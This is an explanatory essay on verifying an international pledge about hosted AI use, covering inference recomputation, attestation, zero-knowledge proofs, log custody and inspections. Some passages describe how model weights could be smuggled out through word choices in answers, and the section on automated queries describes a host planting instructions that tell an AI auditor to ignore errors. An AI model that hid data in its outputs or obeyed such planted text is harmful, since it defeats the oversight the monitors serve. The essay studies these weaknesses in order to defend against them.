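Cheating is more likely to be detected the longer it continues. A monthly check of 3,000 requests has a 26% chance of catching a breach that affects one request in 10,000, but twelve such checks have a 97% chance. Cankaya therefore designs for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Such a state will not cheat if the probability of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the gain. Repeated checks are less reassuring if the state would gain from cheating within days.

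The 95% figure also holds only if the record is complete. If the weapons team's requests travel over an untapped cable, they are missing from the record, and even 300 million samples would not reveal them.

The other assumption is that the verifier recognises every breach in the sample. In the example, 30,000 samples contain three breaches on average. If the audit site's software recognises only half of all breaches, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 78%. If the software also wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests, it produces about 300 false alarms alongside the few real breaches.

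Cankaya suggests using AI agents to judge whether a request served a forbidden purpose. Commenters on the draft objected that such agents would raise many false alarms, and that the verifier would learn to dismiss them. A cheating state could then go undetected even if its forbidden requests were sampled. Cankaya treats how to tell cheating from malfunction as an unsolved problem. The objection is strong against rules about purpose but weaker against a hosted-access pledge, which mostly concerns which model ran and whether its filters were on.

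### Why honest chips disagree

Even those questions aren't easy to answer, because a model often gives different answers to the same request. This happens because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

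Real chips keep more digits but do billions of additions. The order of those additions depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is handling together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, although it was set to always pick the most likely next word.

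The verifier feeds the recorded answer into the model and calculates what the model would have chosen at each point, given everything before it. It does this rather than regenerate the answer because, once one word differs, the rest diverges too. The check takes a single pass through the text and is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer.

The host also has to record a seed, the starting number that determines the model's random choices. With the same seed, the verifier can add the same random noise to the score of every candidate token, and the token with the highest total wins. Karvonen and colleagues measure this gap:

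gap = (score + noise of the verifier's token) − (score + noise of the host's token)

If the verifier and the host choose the same token, the gap is zero. If the verifier's totals are 8.31 for "track" and 8.30 for "follow", and the host wrote "follow", the gap is 0.01. Rounding could easily explain a gap that small, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 4.

To set a tolerance, the team ran the declared model on different chips and with different software, and measured the resulting gaps. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then tested how well the average gap exposed dishonest set-ups, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. The test could identify a model whose weights had only four bits each, a common way to save money, almost perfectly within about 300 tokens. Compressing the model's working memory to eight bits, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000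 tokens to detect.

A wider tolerance makes cheating harder to detect. When the team accepted output from either of two types of NVIDIA chip as honest, it could no longer use the average gap to detect a slight increase in the randomness of its largest model, which had 30 billion parameters. Other ways of combining the gaps restored much of the lost accuracy. The team mainly tested compression and sampling errors, so the results don't show how many tokens are needed to detect a small correction made by fine-tuning.

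Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to do without a tolerance. Cankaya found that ordinary software on NVIDIA chips gives identical results, down to the last bit, if the verifier knows five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the host split the model between chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one number per step. The exceptions were routines in which parallel processes add to the same total in no fixed order. One such routine made Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, impossible to reproduce exactly.

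The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor and tested it on a model with four billion parameters. In one test, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. With checks this exact, any difference counts as a failure, and the verifier should usually detect even a small undeclared change to the weights.

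The cost looks manageable. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya's figures imply that checking 32,000 requests of ordinary length each day would take about 27 server processors. Imitating the chips' rounding would take at least ten times as many processors. Even 1,000 processors would be a small expense for a state checking a fleet of 200,000 AI chips.

The method has so far worked only for NVIDIA chips, and a Chinese host might use Huawei's. The imitation program also doesn't yet cover "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models have this design. Nearly all the models of this kind that Cankaya tested on real chips gave repeatable results, so this is probably an engineering gap. Training is harder to reproduce, and Cankaya's experiments don't cover it.

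### Weights hidden in answers

A host that promised to keep its weights in declared data centres might copy them on purpose or lose them to a thief. A copy sent openly over a monitored link would be fairly easy to notice because the file is so large. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how the weights could instead be hidden in the model's ordinary answers. For example, a thief's program could write "big" for 0 and "large" for 1 wherever either word would fit. Customers would notice nothing, but an accomplice who collected enough answers could reassemble the file.

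Recomputation severely limits this trick. When the model, request and seed are fixed, most positions in an answer have only one correct next token, and the verifier can flag any other choice that rounding doesn't explain. The team tested a model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, in which a freely chosen token could carry around 17 bits. Their check cut that to less than 0.5% of the original capacity, or roughly 0.1 bits per token. They estimate that a theft that would have taken about a day without the check would take more than 200 days with it.

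The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its main text. The difference matters to a host that produces billions of tokens a day.

A very large data centre could still leak a model quickly. Cankaya and colleagues consider 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, or 400 million tokens per second in total. At 0.1 bits per token, these could carry 40 megabits of hidden data per second. A model of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, could be smuggled out in 200,000 seconds, a little over two days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the thief controls every answer, but it shows why exact recomputation would be a large improvement on checks that allow a tolerance.

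Small files are harder to contain than model weights. The same leak could carry a 50-kilobyte guidance program in a hundredth of a second. Limits on outgoing data can therefore slow the copying of a model, but they can't reliably stop a secret job from sending out a few pages of results.

Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the logs and the checking computer can be trusted, that the attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will sample, and that nobody carries the model out on a disk. A company can try to guarantee these conditions against an intruder, but this is much harder when the suspect is a government that controls the building and the guards. Taps also can't reveal a copy that left before they were installed, for example from the data centre that trained the model.

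### Attestation

Chips can also provide signed evidence, called an attestation, of the software they load. The maker puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs that hash with the key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the declared software. A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded the right program, and that program can then report a hash of the weights. It doesn't provide information about chips that send no attestation, or about why a customer wanted an answer.

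Some leading AI chips already have this feature as part of "confidential computing", which protects data from the machine's owner while the chip works on it. For those chips, the main extra cost is setting up and inspecting the system. Harack and colleagues therefore think states could quickly apply attestation to an important share of the world's AI computing. Chips without secure features might need replacing, which would cost far more than adding taps.

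To rely on attestation, China would have to believe that NVIDIA had not given Washington a way to forge it, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei and Beijing. Cankaya's draft mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem. After three decades of work on electronics that rival states could both trust, researchers had succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Attestation is useful between a bank and its cloud provider, who mainly worry about hackers and dishonest staff, but it gives weak support to a pledge between the two states whose companies design the chips.

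### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the host show that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The host first commits to its weights. For a sampled request, it then proves that it knows a secret w for which C(x, w) = y, where C is the model's calculation, x and y are the inputs and outputs that the verifier may see, and w contains the weights and anything else the host keeps private. A valid proof shows that the committed model gives that output. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the host's chips.

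Proofs take a lot of computation to produce. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, needed 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 30,000 proofs a day would occupy about 280 chips, or 0.14% of a fleet of 200,000. In zkLLM's tests, proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that held, a model 100 times larger would need about 2,800 chips for the same number of proofs, though this is a large extrapolation.

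Karvonen and colleagues call such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya's draft assumes one proof for a single pass over the finished answer, which is enough for spot checks, so the lower figure applies here.

Rounding is also a problem for zero-knowledge proofs, which work with whole numbers. AI chips round fractions, so the proved answer may differ slightly from the one the customer received. Cankaya's program could in principle run inside a proof, but doing this with a practical amount of computation is an open problem. Cankaya therefore treats these proofs as a secondary option, to adopt if they become efficient enough. They would still need taps or something similar, since a proof about one request can't show that the host recorded all the others.

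### Six layers of evidence

Because each of these tools can fail, Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four of the verifier's tasks if fully developed.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Attestations and records of what a chip ran | Untrusted suppliers |
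| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many people take part in the cheating and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
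| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Hard for other countries to check |

The sensors work like an electricity audit. If a data centre's declared work should use 60 megawatts and the meter shows 80, something else is probably running. A job that uses a fraction of a percent of the power would go undetected because it would fall within the margin of error.

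Several checks that are mediocre alone can work well together. If three checks each have a 40% chance of exposing a breach and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. In practice they are not fully independent, because they share some weaknesses. Taps and sensors, for example, both need access to the building and a trusted site to analyse the data, so a host can defeat both by turning inspectors away.

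Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that a determined state could evade the technical layers until research had made substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need no new technology and could provide some assurance much sooner. Among the technical problems, later papers have made the clearest progress on rounding. Secure audit sites and hardware that both sides accept are still mostly proposals.

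### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues found that states could already verify many kinds of AI agreement, such as one to pool resources for a shared project, but could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute. They estimated that states could probably do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's AI hardware.

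The report's second finding is that detailed rules on mobile devices, especially weapons, would remain very hard to verify. It rates their verifiability as only "limited" even after five years of serious work. This favours a hosted-access pledge over a ban on particular weapons, because the pledge is mostly about data centres. However, the pledge also addresses the danger less directly than a ban would.

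The third finding is that governments can improve their options now. They could track advanced chips, pay for research and keep AI data centres away from secret military sites so that a later inspection would expose less.

The estimate of several months looks optimistic for a complete system, because it covers devices but not a jointly guarded audit site. The report also lists the cost and time of installing such hardware at scale as open questions. Almost a year later, the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed was still a simulation. They expected a small team of engineers to build a demonstration device in a few months, which suggests that the main thing lacking so far has been effort. "A few years" is plausible for declared data centres, counted from when governments start paying for prototypes and attacking them to find their weaknesses.

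### Finding undeclared sites

Taps and attestation don't help with a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a government and its domestic companies could secretly build one together. Cankaya agreed the problem was very important and said the solutions were more political than technical.

**Chip accounting** is the most direct approach. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so states could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre and investigate any that went missing. Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The other 10,000 might be broken, in storage or at a secret site. If one copy of a large model needs 160 chips, the missing ones could run more than 60 copies. To rule out even one copy, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.98% of the chips.

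Chips sold before the agreement would make this even harder, since they may not have been tracked. So would the most powerful gaming processors, which Harack and colleagues describe as nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

**Energy use** can reveal large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and a power supply of that size is hard to hide. But 160 H100s need only 112 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building or a diesel generator can provide.

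**Satellite images** are also better for detecting large sites than small ones. They can show a new substation, rows of cooling units or a very large building, but not what the computers inside are doing. Adding a few racks to an existing military base would cause no change visible by satellite. Baker and colleagues treat images and public records as supplements to their six layers because these sources are less robust.

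These methods are therefore more likely to find a secret training project than a secret copy of a finished model. Even training might become harder to spot if developers learn to spread it over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues deliberately assume they will.

**Whistleblowers** could report a data centre even if it can't be identified from outside. The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of how likely this is, with f as the chance that one insider reports the site in a given year. If that chance is 1% and 300 people know the secret, the probability of at least one report that year is 95%. If only ten people know, it is about 10%. The true figures would probably be lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, and an engineer who told a foreign state about a secret military site would risk a long prison sentence.

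A pledge could give staff a protected way to report breaches, though they would have to trust it to protect them from their own government. Intelligence agencies would look for the site in any case. If they found it, they might be unable to show anyone the evidence without exposing the person who supplied it.

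## Inspectors, secrecy and custody of the logs

Like intelligence agencies, hosts of AI models hold evidence they can't show. Their usage logs are the best record of how people use a model, but the logs are full of other people's secrets. A patient describes symptoms, a carmaker pastes in code for an unreleased car, and an intelligence analyst asks for a translation of an intercepted phone call. A Chinese inspector who read the analyst's request in an American log might learn whose phone the Americans had tapped.

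If the host removed the secret parts of the logs before an inspection, the inspector couldn't see the military requests they most wanted to check.

### Who keeps the record

A host can safely keep its own logs if it can't change them unnoticed. *Mandato*, a system for recording what AI agents do, links its records in a chain. As *Mandato* (2026) explains, each record gets a hash, which also covers the hash before it:

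hash of record *i* = H(hash of record *i* − 1, contents of record *i*)

If the host deletes record 500, record 501 no longer fits the chain. The system also seals and timestamps a summary of the records at regular intervals. An inspector who holds these summaries can later check, without trusting the host, that nobody has altered or removed any records.

The host can also replace sensitive details with hashes and reveal the details later if necessary. Short details such as phone numbers need extra protection, because an inspector could hash every number in a country and look for a match. The host can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into each hash.

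The chain can't reveal a request that the host never logged, so the states would still need taps on the cables.

A host has enough storage space to keep logs for much longer than 30 days. If it answers 100 million requests a day, and each request and its answer take up 10 kilobytes, a year of records fills 365 terabytes, which fits on a few dozen large hard disks. The bigger problem is that a year's archive is much more attractive to thieves than a month's. The states could encrypt it with two keys, one for the host's government and one for the inspectors, so that neither could open it alone. The pledge would then have to treat a refusal to use the key as a breach, because otherwise the government could hide incriminating records by withholding its key.

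### Four ways to examine the logs

| Arrangement | What the other state receives | How the inspected state could cheat | Cost to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by a national regulator | A summary or certificate | Tell the regulator what to write | Very low |
| Independent auditors | The auditors' conclusions | Choose friendly auditors or show them only part of the system | Company secrets may leak |
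| An international inspectorate | Findings from visits to the site | Delay entry, cover equipment or remove evidence | Foreigners enter secure buildings |
| Automated queries | Agreed answers, such as true or false | Supply false records or text that misleads the software | Low for each question, but the answers add up |

A national regulator can see more than any other inspector, because its staff can get clearance to read classified requests. But it works for the government whose promise is in doubt. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, does not cover the main difficulty here, which is how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The regulator's reports are still useful, because they commit its government to specific statements that other evidence may later contradict.

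Independent auditors are harder for a government to control, but they need access that AI companies are reluctant to give. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to map the risks of such access. It was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. At the lowest of its three levels of access, an outsider can only send requests and read the answers. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's internal workings or the ability to fine-tune it, and the highest includes the weights and training data.

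An auditor who examines the weights directly needs close to the highest level of access, where Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high. Carelessness is also a danger. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after the work ends add to the risk at every level.

The report recommends technical measures such as logins that expire automatically and secure environments from which nobody can export data. It also recommends vetting auditors and signing contracts that require them to destroy data. Contracts work between companies that can sue each other, but an American company would struggle to enforce such a contract against a Chinese auditor backed by Beijing.

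Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for access, so companies decide case by case. Their study excludes government regulators, and none of its seven types of access covers customers' conversations, which an auditor working under a pledge would also need to examine.

Checking a government that might be lying also requires a very demanding audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level audit scale by Brundage and colleagues. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues call such audits "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

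### What inspectors can see on a visit

States in bilateral treaties usually inspect each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left.

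An international inspectorate would be more neutral, so a government would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. But it would be hard to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at existing agencies at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the inspectorate also excluded Americans and Chinese, it would rule out most of the people who have run frontier models.

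The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* shows how foreign inspectors can enter a secret site without seeing everything in it. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any place where one member suspects another of a breach. Under "managed access", the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach.

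This suits a chemical plant, where inspectors can test a wipe or a soil sample while the computers stay covered, but not a data centre, where they need to inspect the computers themselves. The convention's limits on sampling are a more useful model. The inspected state may restrict a chemical test to whether certain substances are present, which protects its other secrets. An automated query about a log similarly limits what inspectors learn.

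The timetable is also too slow for software. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, five days in all. A chemical plant may still hold traces by then, but a host can shut down a secret copy of a model and clear the memory it used within minutes. Inspectors may check commercial vehicles leaving the site but not people, who could carry the weights out on a disk. Visits are therefore most useful for checking the splitters, cables and sealed records that inspectors put in place beforehand.

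### Questions with four possible answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes letting an AI model read the secret data for the inspector. The model runs inside a protected part of a computer, and both sides can examine its code. The inspector sends questions to the model, which searches the files for evidence, and a fixed filter limits its replies to true, false, unsure or error.

Rowstron, who works at a British government research agency, tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The inspector asked, for instance, whether the code implemented the method in the paper. The system could tell the right code from the wrong code without showing the inspector any of it. An inspector checking a pledge might ask, "Did the declared classifiers screen every request in this sample?"

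Each reply is one of four, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Nobody could steal a model's weights at that rate, but many military secrets are short. Forty true-or-false answers can distinguish about 1.1 trillion possibilities. The Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so a hostile inspector could use those answers to narrow down a place named in a log to an area slightly larger than a basketball court.

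The states would therefore have to agree on the inspectors' questions as well as the answers. A fixed list of questions would prevent this kind of search, but it would also stop inspectors from following up on an odd reply.

The host can try to cheat by hiding instructions in its files, such as a line telling the AI auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't avoid reading such text, so the system keeps a signed record of everything the auditor saw, which could reveal the trick later. But only the inspected party can decrypt the full record. A court could order a company to decrypt it but couldn't force the US or Chinese government to. To verify a pledge between states this way, the states would need to let a neutral panel decrypt the record.

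The protected computer is another weak point because rivals would distrust each other's chips. The states could instead run the AI auditor at a neutral site, an arrangement that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed for checks on training.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a trusted auditor, but it works best for exact calculations, and deciding whether a request served a weapons programme depends on judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether such proofs could also cover conclusions that depend on judgement, using the example of a physician who reviews confidential medical records.

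People can also give limited answers. Baker and colleagues describe a room in which an engineer compares the host's secret declarations with their own knowledge of the work. Representatives of both sides supervise but can't see the screen. The engineer can report a contradiction without handing over the documents. To protect engineers who report one, the host would send many employees on regular visits of equal length.

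### Does more assurance mean more spying?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell a test from an earthquake when seismograph readings were ambiguous, but they could also spy. The treaty signed that year was a partial ban that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

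In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that AI agreements face a similar conflict, and that it reinforces itself. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The restriction leaves doubt, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access, and that demand increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can worsen the conflict, because a rival may learn more from the same data, including data it collected years earlier.

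Daley's example is a treaty on large training runs, under which inspectors might learn how many chips a country has and how quickly it can start using them. Usage logs are even more sensitive because they could reveal what an army is planning.

The designs above answer much of this objection for routine checks. If a sealed site examines 30,000 random requests and finds nothing wrong, the rival learns only that they passed. The volume of traffic can also stay secret, because a tap can send one hash a minute however many requests pass through it. Otherwise, a sudden rise in traffic at a military data centre might reveal an operation.

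Some leakage remains, since a rival can combine the answers with satellite images, job advertisements and its own intelligence. Daley proposes requiring "filterability", meaning the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Rowstron's fixed replies are a step towards this, but Daley considers it unproven that such a system would hold up against a state.

Secrecy is a much stronger objection once a check fails. If a check at the audit site shows that an army's request bypassed the classifiers, the inspectors will want to read the request, and the army will say that it is secret. Limiting the answers given to inspectors only delays this conflict, but it does narrow the dispute from the whole archive to a few records, which a neutral panel might be able to examine.

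The smallest breach the system must be able to catch is also a political choice, because opponents can always think of a smaller one. Daley suggests that both governments test the tools together before negotiations begin, so that they know what the tools can detect and what information the tools reveal.

### Who may demand an explanation

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member with doubts about another can demand an explanation, and the other has ten days to reply. A member can also go through the Executive Council, a group of member states that oversees the treaty. If the answer is inadequate, the council can ask for a group of experts to examine the evidence. If the doubts remain after 60 days, the member can request a special session of all members.

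A member can demand a challenge inspection without waiting for any of this. The council has 12 hours to block a frivolous or abusive request and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. In a pledge between only the United States and China, nobody would be left to vote, so the two countries would have to either use an outside panel or accept every demand.

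States use the explanation procedure, but a deadline doesn't guarantee a satisfactory answer. On 5 March 2026 five European countries sent Russia a joint request, and Russia answered in eight days, according to *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention. The reply apparently didn't settle the matter, since the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France followed up with another letter on 4 May.

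No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had instead asked for less formal missions to countries including Syria and Ukraine. The OPCW also reported practical obstacles; for example, 51 members had not said where inspectors should enter their country.

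Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of challenges to states' reluctance to accuse a country with a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would help if Washington suspected a breach of a pledge but didn't want to upset trade talks.

False alarms would be a serious problem if every anomaly triggered an inspection. A system that checked 100 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1% of the checks would cause 52 needless inspections a year. It would be better for an anomaly to trigger an automatic request for records, with a visit only if the records didn't explain it. Ten days is too long to wait for the records, because the host should already have them. The pledge could require the host to preserve them immediately and open them at the audit site within a day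 or two.

### Telling a breach from an error

Large computer systems fail frequently, so a suspicious finding will often be a technical fault. The most important question is whether the problem recurs on the same equipment or with the same customer.

| Finding | Points to an error | Points to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| An answer doesn't match the declared model | Mismatches come from one faulty chip and affect many customers | Mismatches follow one customer from chip to chip |
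| Records behind some hashes are missing | Unrelated records on the same disk are missing too | Only one agency's records are missing |
| Requests bypassed the classifiers | Every customer's requests did so after a faulty update | The settings exempt one account |
| The chips did more work than the logs show | The host can produce the missing job and run it again | The host can't or won't say what the chips were doing |

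Suppose three records are missing and all belong to a customer that accounts for 1% of the traffic. If the host lost records at random, the chance of all three being that customer's would be 0.01³, or one in a million. But a customer such as an intelligence agency may have its own servers, and one broken disk there would lose only that customer's records. The inspectors would then need to examine the disk, the repair records and the taps' hashes from before the failure.

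A host is more believable if it reports a fault before the inspectors ask, and can show when the fault began, than if it offers an explanation days later. Repeated faults that always affect the same ministry should count against the host, even if each has a plausible cause.

*How to Catch a GPU* doesn't specify what should happen after inspectors confirm a violation. Daley suggests scaling the response to the offence, from more intrusive inspections to suspending access to each other's markets. More frequent sampling would be a proportionate response to a first unexplained gap in the logs, and a government could accept it without admitting guilt.
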